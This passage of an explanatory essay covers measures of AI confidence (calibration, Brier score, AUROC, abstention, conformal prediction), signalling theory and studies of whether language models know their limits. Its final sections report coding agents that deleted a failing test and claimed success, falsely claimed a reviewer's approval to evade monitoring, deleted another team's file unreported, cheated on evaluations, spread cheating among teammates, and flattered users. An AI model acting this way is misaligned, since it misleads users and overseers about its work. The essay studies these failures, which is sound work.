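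Statisticians call the Brier score a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that a system gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually assigns. If the true chance of being right is q and the system reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the case is. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p equals q. If B reported 97% on the scans where its real chance is 62%, its expected penalty on each would rise by 0.35², or about 0.12.

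The score also splits into parts. As Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, explain, it combines *reliability* (calibration error in squared form), *resolution* (how far the success rate at each confidence level departs from the overall rate) and *uncertainty* (how unpredictable success is in general):

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

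For both scan readers, reliability is 0 and uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A's resolution is 0 and B's is 0.8 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.28² = 0.0196, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. A measure of confidence can also have worse calibration than another but better resolution. When Ghosh and colleagues tested small language models, agreement between repeated answers had about twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

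But a system can have a good Brier score without good self-monitoring. Suppose system C is right on 990 of 1,000 scans and reports 99% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.0099, far better than B's, although its confidence is as uninformative as A's. The hospital should probably still buy C, because very high competence can make up for poor self-monitoring. But testing whether a system can tell its good outputs from its bad ones requires a different measure.

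### Discrimination

*Discrimination* is the ability of a confidence signal to separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). Testers choose a confidence threshold and calculate two shares, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets out:

- true positive rate = right outputs at or above the threshold / all right outputs
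- false positive rate = wrong outputs at or above the threshold / all wrong outputs

Researchers plot the share of right outputs with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong outputs above it, for every threshold, and measure the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

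System A gives every output the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. For B, 776 of the 900 right outputs are in the more confident group, and 76 of the 100 wrong ones are in the less confident group. A random right output therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one about 66% of the time and equal confidence about 31% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If B reported 20% and 10% instead of 97% and 62%, its AUROC would not change, but a physician who took the numbers literally would ignore a very good system. Depending only on order is an advantage when the signal is not meant as a probability. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because one of its signals is how often a model repeats the same answer.

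Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated because the answers it gives 60% are never right, but anyone who has seen its record can read "95%" as right and "60%" as wrong. If a model instead reports 90% for every answer, relabelling its reports cannot show which answers are right.

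*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies to AI a further distinction from psychologists' research on how well people know their own minds. *Bias* is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. *Sensitivity* is discrimination, which AUROC measures. *Efficiency* compares how well a system monitors itself with how well it does the task. When a system must choose between "clot" and "no clot", d′ measures how well it tells the two apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ below 1 means that the confidence ratings lack some of the information the system used for the task.

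Cacioli points out that this ratio makes no sense for open-ended questions, because a chatbot asked for the capital of Mongolia is not choosing between two options. Cacioli instead measures how much uncertainty about correctness the confidence signal removes:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the *entropy* of correctness, or how uncertain we are whether an output is right before we see its confidence. I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 for A and about 0.26 for B, so B's confidence removes about a quarter of the uncertainty. In Cacioli's tests, the ratio ranked four small language models in the same order as their gains from abstention, but accuracy did not. Four models are too few to show that this holds generally.

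All these measures need correct labels. Cacioli corrected an earlier finding that the less accurate models monitored themselves better, because the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often when the answer was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. For an AI that reads medical scans, the label is often a radiologist's opinion, which can also be wrong.

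An average can also hide the differences between domains that matter on Jones's account. A scan reader with an overall AUROC of 0.81 may score only 0.5 on children's scans. The physician needs to know that before she relies on its confidence about a child's scan, so testers should report each domain separately.

### Answering fewer cases

A system can use its confidence to decide when to stay silent. *Abstention* means declining to answer or act because success is too unlikely. If a system answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold, two numbers describe the result:

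- coverage = cases answered / all cases
- selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if the confidence signal discriminates well. This is why *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) says selective answering depends on discrimination. With a threshold of 80%, system B answers 800 scans and gets 3% of them wrong. System A answers every scan if the threshold is below 90% and none if it is above. If the hospital withholds 200 scans from system A at random, the system still gets 10% of the rest wrong.

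The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a wrong output costs E, asking a radiologist costs c, and the radiologist always settles the case. Letting the system answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so it should abstain when

1 − p > c / E

If a wrong output is 20 times as bad as waking a radiologist, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5%. B would then answer the scans on which it reports 97% confidence and refer the rest. If a wrong output is 50 times as bad, the limit is 2%, and B should refer everything. A missed clot is usually worse than a false alarm, so a hospital would want a lower limit for outputs of "no clot" than for outputs of "clot".

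*Deferral* means passing a case to a person or another system. Radiologists and other experts also make mistakes, so the rule is to defer a case when the person or other system is more likely to get it right. This rule ignores the cost of the person's time.

Suppose the hospital can send 200 scans to a person who is right 85% of the time. With B, it sends the 200 scans on which B's confidence is 62%. The person gets 170 of them right and B gets 776 of the other 800 right, for a total of 946. With A, the hospital has to pick the 200 scans at random. The person again gets 170 right, but A gets only 720 of the rest right, for a total of 890, which is ten fewer than A would have got right alone. B's team gets 56 more scans right than A's even though the two systems are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, so calibration alone is not self-monitoring.

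This calculation assumes that the person is right 85% of the time on the scans that are hard for B. Those scans may be hard for people too, for instance because the patient moved. If the person got only 60% of the 200 right, the team would get 896 right, and B would do better alone. Good deferral therefore requires information about the person's accuracy on the deferred cases as well as the system's own.

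### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can provide a guarantee about a system's answers even if its confidence values are poor. The hospital sets aside, say, 999 scans with known answers. It scores each one by how badly the right answer fitted the system's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the system gave to that answer. For a 95% guarantee, the cutoff is the 950th smallest score. For each new scan, the system then lists every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. The list can contain "clot", "no clot", both or occasionally neither, and on average it includes the right answer at least 95% of the time. A list with both answers means that the physician cannot use the system's output to rule out either one at this level.

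The guarantee assumes that new scans are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined scans is equally likely. A new scanner can break this assumption without any warning from the system.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 5% of scans show clots, a system that always lists only "no clot" meets the 95% guarantee and misses every clot. The hospital can prevent this by setting separate cutoffs for scans with and without clots. It can also set separate cutoffs for groups of patients, but only for groups with enough old scans.

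### When a signal deserves belief

Testers can compare confidence with outcomes, but the physician may have only a number on a screen and a vendor's brochure. A vendor can easily put "97%" on either, whether or not the figure is accurate. Jones says that richly trustworthy people signal reliably, but recipients still need a way to tell reliable signals from false ones. Goodman and Milne (2024), in *Signalling and rich trustworthiness in data-driven healthcare*, call this the "trustworthiness recognition problem". A trustworthy institution and an untrustworthy one may send the public the same message.

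Biologists and economists have studied similar problems. One solution is a signal whose cost keeps impostors from sending it. Goodman and Milne give the example of hunters, because a bad hunter cannot easily pass for a good one when everyone can see what he brings back to camp. It isn't enough for the signal to be expensive, since it must be more expensive for the incompetent:

cost to the competent < gain from being believed < cost to the incompetent

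Suppose a contract with the hospital is worth 1 million dollars to a vendor. An advertising campaign costs 300,000 dollars whether the vendor's scan reader is good or bad, so both kinds of vendor will pay for it and the hospital can't tell from the campaign which kind it is dealing with. A successful trial on 10,000 new scans might also cost a good vendor 300,000 dollars, but a bad vendor would first have to build a better scan reader, perhaps for 3 million dollars, so it would do better to give up the contract.

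A signal can also be credible because someone can check it. British restaurants receive a hygiene rating from 0 to 5 after an inspection, and many display it in the window. Goodman and Milne say the rating is hard to fake because the restaurant has to pay for the hygiene practices that earn it. Diners then trust the Food Standards Agency, which maintains the ratings, more than the restaurant. The agency must itself be trustworthy, but it is easier to monitor than thousands of kitchens.

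Penalties can also deter false claims if they are large enough. A vendor who gains 1 million dollars by overstating a system's accuracy, and has a 20% chance of being caught, expects to profit from lying unless the penalty is above 5 million dollars. A proper scoring rule applies the same idea to confidence. Any overstatement makes the expected score worse, so training a system on that score does not reward exaggeration.

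Goodman and Milne apply signalling theory to health data. Many people doubt that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) will store their data safely or refrain from selling it. Goodman and Milne argue that publishing documents is not enough, and that organisations should spend resources on communication that suits particular audiences and lets them hold the organisation to account. AI developers should likewise disclose their training data and its biases, and explain their systems' decisions. Goodman and Milne conclude that developers who spend resources on this are more recognisably and richly trustworthy than those who don't.

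The conclusion seems hasty. Preparing a training set for publication might take a bad developer no more work than a good one. The two differ in how much damage they would suffer if a competent reader found faults, so publication is a weak signal when nobody competent reads the training set. Goodman and Milne also cite evidence that physicians trust AI tools more when the tools show their steps, but this evidence concerns trust rather than trustworthiness.

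They acknowledge other limits. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that costly signals would lead patients to trust the right institutions. A signal also covers only one quality, as a hygiene rating doesn't measure how the food tastes. Concentrating on what others can see may also change behaviour for the worse. For example, Food Standards Agency staff may have written less down and discussed more informally after the agency committed to publishing its papers. People can also deceive themselves, so an engineer who sincerely wants to help the NHS but also wants a promotion may play down the poor quality of a model's training data.

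### Signals from AI developers

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) extends the analysis to everything an AI company does that others can observe, including its ethics principles, its audits and its scores on tests of fairness. These signal beneficence if they indicate that the company's technology and methods will benefit society. A signal's meaning depends on who sends it, who receives it and what each of them wants.

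Some signals are hard to fake. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which a weak gazelle cannot do. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are a less reliable signal, because some harmless frogs have the same colours. A company's ethics principles are more like the colours. The employees who wrote them may be sincere, but their sincerity is a poor guide to what the company will do when following the principles costs it money.

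Rosenstock explains why deception can persist even if people learn to ignore unreliable signals. A customer who buys a 5-kilogram bag of rice and finds only 2 kilograms in it stops trusting that seller, but still trusts weights given in kilograms, because most labels are honest. Small exaggerations are harder to notice, especially when the terms are vague. AI companies know much more about their systems than their customers do, and they can mislead without saying anything false by reporting a good result on one measure and leaving out a poor result on a related one. For example, the vendor of system A could truthfully advertise a calibration error of zero without mentioning discrimination.

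Signals can also lose their meaning once people reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the best-known story, a colonial government in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. If hospitals bought scan readers for their low calibration error, vendors could win sales easily by measuring their system's overall accuracy and printing that number on every scan, which would turn a system like B into one like A.

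A signal can fail without anyone trying to corrupt it. Rosenstock describes how ChatGPT made a good essay weaker evidence that a student had learned something. The same has happened to fluent technical prose. Writing a convincing paragraph about drug doses once took some knowledge of the subject, so readers could treat the prose as weak evidence of competence, but a language model can now write one whether or not the dose is right.

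Rosenstock also considers what signals could show that a system or company meets Jones's definition of trustworthiness. They would have to show that it is competent, that it recognizes someone is relying on it, and that this recognition affects its actions in the right way. Past performance is evidence of competence, and testers can look inside a system for data that represents a user's reliance. The third condition is the hardest to detect, and Rosenstock suggests that research on explainable AI could help. An explanation would then have to show that the physician's reliance was one of the reasons for what the scan reader did, which is more specific than showing how it reached an output.

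The framework is useful as a set of questions for a regulator to ask before demanding a new disclosure, such as who could fake it and what companies would do if it became a target. It does not tell the physician which signals to believe. Rosenstock doubts that any single account of how context determines a signal's meaning will fit every case, and no one has yet systematically tested the framework on an actual company's record.

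### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare language models by their scores on standard tests, most of which do not penalise false claims. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting that they do not know. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

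Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. To maximise its score, a model asked for a stranger's birthday should name a date, even though it has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under the same scoring, system B would lose points by using its self-monitoring. If B abstained on the 200 scans it was unsure about, its score would fall from 900 to 776, while A would still score 900.

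Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. Answering pays on average only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, system B should abstain on its 200 uncertain scans, which gives it a score of 776 − 3 × 24 = 704. System A's confidence of 90% is above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores 900 − 3 × 100 = 600. B now scores higher than A because of its self-monitoring.

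Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric" in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four models 4,326 factual questions and tried a simple safeguard, in which a model abstained if two of its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to drop it. When the questions stated the scoring, versions with the safeguard scored higher than those without it at every penalty.

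Kalai and colleagues use the term *behavioural calibration* for a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. Testers can check this from the model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds. They don't need to ask it for a probability, which avoids awkward statements such as a chatbot saying it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

The derivation proves that this kind of marking rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the marking causes. Kalai and colleagues identify another cause in the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover partial answers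 or useful questions. Goodhart's law also applies, since a model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and keep guessing when a patient asks a question without one.

### What the scores leave out

The measures cover different parts of Jones's account.

| Measure | Conditions it bears on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competence | Whether the system knows which outputs are likely to be wrong |
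| Calibration error | Signalling, in that the numbers are correct on average | Self-monitoring from case to case |
| Brier score | Competence, self-monitoring and signalling combined | Which of the three produced the score |
| AUROC | Self-monitoring | Whether users can take the numbers literally |
| Error at a given coverage | Self-monitoring, when the system uses it to decide whether to answer | Whether anyone else would do better on the remaining cases |
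| Conformal prediction | Signalling, with a guarantee on average | Small groups of patients, and cases unlike the old ones |
| Score with a stated penalty | Self-monitoring, and holding back when the risk is too high | Stakes that nobody has stated |

None of these measures shows whether the user understands the signal. Suppose system B's screen reads "No clot, 62%", which means a 38% chance of a clot, far too high to send anyone home. A tired physician might read it as a 62% chance of a clot, or as "probably fine". She might also have stopped looking at the number weeks ago. In that case nobody would refer the uncertain scans and the hospital would get 900 right instead of 946, but B's Brier score would still be 0.0704, because the formula includes only the system's confidence and the outcome. Measuring what physicians believe and do requires experiments with people.

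The scores also cannot show whether a system responds to people's reliance on it, because the formulas do not include who is relying on the answer. A tester could give more weight to scans from patients waiting to go home, but then the tester, not the system, would be taking their reliance into account.

A stated penalty comes a little closer to Jones's account, since the system has to adjust to what the person asking needs. But by stating the penalty, that person has done part of the job Jones gives to the trusted party, who has to work out what others expect.

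## Tests of how well AI models know and report their limits

Researchers have run the same measures we applied to the imaginary systems A, B and C on language models that people use every day. They have also tested whether models can predict how a task will go, notice changes in their own internal activity and report honestly on finished work. Few of these tests involve medical images, so they resemble someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose more than the physician with her scan.

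### Confidence in single answers

Kadavath and others (2022) showed that models can state calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately, according to ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *ConfidenceBench*. To test how well newer models do this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions require picturing a physical scene, a quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter require recalling a particular word from a well-known text. The rest concern facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving the probability that they were right.

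Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and reported 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence values were close to 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident about physical scenes and remembered words. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

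ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that the best models can match or beat the human baseline. But a Brier score also rewards knowing more, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right while the volunteer got 70.5%. If each had simply reported their own average accuracy on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying its confidence from question to question therefore cut Gemini's score by about 28%, and it cut the volunteer's by about half. On this comparison the volunteer was much the better self-monitor. One volunteer is hardly a sample, though, and internet access may have helped, because someone who has just found the right page of *Harry Potter* online can be sure of the fifth word.

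The best models were underconfident about the unknowable questions. They reported about 25% confidence, which would be right for a guesser, but they answered correctly far more often than that. They presumably had some relevant knowledge, perhaps of what kiosks in Madrid tend to look like, that their reported confidence did not reflect. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this better than overconfidence for most uses. It is still a failure of self-monitoring, like the trainee's when he sends the consultant scans that he reads well.

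Newer models can still be very overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) includes a pilot study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about what courts had ruled. The model was free to abstain, but when no option was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its calibration error was 0.29, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same questions.

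GPT-6 Luna's confidence was somewhat informative. When the researchers made it abstain below 90% confidence, its wrong picks fell to about the same level as when a specialised model could veto its answers. But they needed questions with known answers to find that threshold. A lawyer who uses the model in an untested field cannot know whether 90% is a sensible cutoff there, even from benchmarks in other fields. She would also have to ask for the model's confidence, because language models do not usually state it, whereas Jones expects a trustworthy person to volunteer it.

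### Declining to answer

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and others, tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question. According to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, training models to reason could make them worse at abstaining and lead them to give confident false answers. The result was discouraging because developers were relying on reasoning to improve models at almost everything else.

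Later results are more encouraging. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on four sets of questions. The models answered each question and then could abstain. In all sixteen combinations of model and question set, they abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on ones they had got right. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% across the combinations, so the pattern held for both easy and hard questions. This shows that reasoning models can, to some extent, identify which answers to withhold. It does not refute AbstentionBench, because the 2026 experiment did not compare the models with versions that lacked reasoning training.

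The most current figures come from a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal counts as zero, with totals ranging from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that when the test first came out, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

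This progress reflects gains in both knowledge and restraint. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43 in a snapshot from Artificial Analysis, which means it got about 24% wrong. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly and gets about 12% wrong. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 73%, rather than declining or answering in part. For Fable 5.2, that share fell to about 57%. The new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so easier questions do not explain the improvement.

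When Fable 5.2 does not know something, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline to answer. This is partly reasonable, because the test deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A pharmacist would want a much stricter threshold. About 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gives are wrong, and the score does not show whether it would withhold more of them if told that a patient's dose depended on the answer.

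Artificial Analysis also ranks models by what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, lead with 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%. Judging by its name, it has under two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model with very little knowledge can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, like the man in Jones's account who makes it clear that nobody can count on him for anything. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

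### Predicting success before a task

Before an agent spends a day on a long job and changes a user's files, the user needs to know whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success.

In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chance of success.

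The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time, and could see how its earlier contracts had gone. If it accepted a contract, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose contracts that the model had an even chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

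GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts it was offered, and it made money. Its ability to tell which tasks it could do had not improved, but it earned more because it began to use that ability, declining contracts where it estimated a lower chance of success. No model fully corrected its estimates, and all of them still predicted success more than half the time, although they could do only half the tasks.

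Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. Their losses came from bad self-assessment rather than bad reasoning about risk. Sonnet 3.5's decisions also changed much more than its stated confidence did, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion. Someone who read only its stated probabilities would have overestimated its willingness to take on work.

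The third experiment used 499 real, multi-step software problems. After every step, the model estimated its chance of finishing successfully. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

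The newest models in these experiments were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have since released several generations of better models, and the size of the error may well have changed. The experiments also did not compare the models with people, who are not very good at predicting their own performance either. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and others in which models predicted their own results on trivia about as well as people did, or better.

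### True reports and lucky guesses

A model could do fairly well in the contract experiment without tracking its own abilities. Its training data includes a great deal about which programming jobs tend to go wrong, so it could estimate how hard a task is for programmers in general and report that. Similarly, a trainee in his first week might tell the physician that he sometimes misses small clots because a textbook says that beginners do. His report may be true and useful, but he would have said the same thing if he were unusually good at finding small clots and terrible at finding large ones.

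To test whether a model has special access to its own abilities, testers could give a second model the same task descriptions and record of past results, and have it predict the first model's successes. If the second model predicts them equally well, the first model's estimates are no evidence of special access. A good estimate from general knowledge is enough for many purposes, but it fails when a system's weaknesses differ from what people would expect, and users most need to know about those weaknesses.

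A stricter method changes something inside the model that it could not learn about by reading. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced one such method, *concept injection*, in 2025. Researchers find the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, add it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a response as a success only if the model reports noticing something and correctly names the concept. A response does not count if the model mentions the concept before recognising that something was injected, because it could have inferred this from its own words.

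*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there had been none. The result depended heavily on where the researchers added the pattern, and for Opus 4.1, success peaked about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. When they added the pattern in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without any sign of noticing the injection.

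These results are better evidence of self-monitoring than any confidence score. The model cannot infer the correct response from the text of the conversation, and the near absence of false alarms rules out a general tendency to claim it has noticed something. Detecting that a concept was injected is stronger evidence than naming the concept. If researchers inject the concept of bread, the model becomes more likely to talk about bread anyway, so naming it proves little. But the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of having been tampered with. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that some researchers therefore regard detection as the strongest existing test for ruling out reports that are true but do not come from the state they describe.

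Critics have looked for other ways a model might detect an injection. An injection could make the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, but Godet found above-chance detection on a task that did not involve a yes or no answer. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with open models and concluded that these models can detect that something is odd but cannot reliably identify what it is. When asked to name the injected concept, they often default to common words.

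*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately and asks how they do it. A model might represent its own state as disturbed, which would be self-monitoring. But the injection might instead make the conversation seem irregular, and the model would then be reporting on the conversation. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a further control in which they make the text odd to a similar degree without directly changing the model's internal activity. A model that monitors itself should respond differently to the injection and the odd text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models that detect injections cannot reliably tell them from such changes in the text.

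*Latent Introspection* also found that open models can have information about themselves that they do not report. When asked about an injection, the models denied it by default, but the probabilities they assigned to possible answers shifted when an injection had taken place. In Jones's terms, they had something like self-monitoring but lacked signalling.

Rivera and Africa trained a model specifically to detect injections, and it then detected up to 95.5% of them with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes this as a sign that models have introspective abilities that ordinary prompting does not reveal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that the training may have installed a new mechanism for this one task. The second interpretation seems safer until someone shows that such a model is also better at noticing other things about itself, such as which of its answers are wrong.

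The physician might not care who is right. A scan reader that detects and reports irregularities can warn her about a blurred scan, whether or not it represents its own state. But a system that reports only irregularities won't warn her when it misreads an ordinary scan, and nobody has yet shown that noticing a planted concept helps a model catch such errors.

### Reporting what it did

Agents also report on work they have finished, and users often depend entirely on these reports. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026) analyzed 8,600 real user sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests.

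Better self-monitoring would not have helped in that session, because the agent mentioned the deleted test in its reasoning shortly before writing a cheerful summary that left it out. At a rate of 2%, someone who gives an agent ten jobs a day could expect a seriously false report about once a week. Zhang also found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of sessions, including false claims by agents that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

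Some agents cheat to produce a result instead of reporting that they could not get one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

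Gray Swan publishes the results model by model, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported those for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
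| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest and highest cheating rates are very far apart, though the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to mean much. Google's three models span most of the range, so a developer's name can be a poor guide to how its agents behave. The lowest rates show that cheating is not inevitable in capable agents, but not that these agents admit when they are stuck. An agent could avoid cheating and still hand in bad work without comment.

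The leading developers' models look worse in harder tests. Britain's AI Security Institute used another language model to review agents' reasoning and actions in its cybersecurity evaluations and flag rule-breaking. The institute treats the rates it found as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. All five frontier models cheated at some point, and when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That last figure is hard to interpret, because a model that admits what it did but disputes that it was wrong is more open than one that denies doing it.

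Sometimes a model may not have understood what the testers wanted. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told that testers wanted to measure its chess ability. In all 20 attempts, Astra used an available chess program and did not disclose this in its final report. Hoang thought that a model trained to use tools could fairly count them as part of its ability. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts.

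Five attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that part of what testers count as cheating is a disagreement about the rules. The model's failure to mention the program is harder to excuse, because even if using it was allowed, anyone who read the report would have taken 19 wins and a draw as a measure of the model's own chess. A good signaller would have foreseen that conclusion and corrected it.

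### Pressure from users and other agents

Most of these tests put a question to a model once and record what it does, so they don't measure what happens when a user pushes back. Karnatak and colleagues consider a system trustworthy only if its warnings survive such pressure. A model could report 60% confidence on a benchmark but 95% to a user who has just said that the answer seems obvious. Testers measure such behaviour separately as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17% on Gray Swan's sycophancy test, where the best score is zero. None of the calibration results above measures how much a model's stated confidence would change under the same pressure.

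Other agents can have an even stronger influence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in November with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the record showed that the teammate's work had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

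The habit also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These experiments randomised what the agents saw, so they show that seeing cheating causes agents to cheat. A low rate in a table like Gray Swan's, which comes from tests of single agents, may therefore not hold when a company runs its agents in teams. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on confidence, to test whether a model that honestly reports doubt when working alone still does so among agents that express confidence.

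### Reading a model's activity from outside

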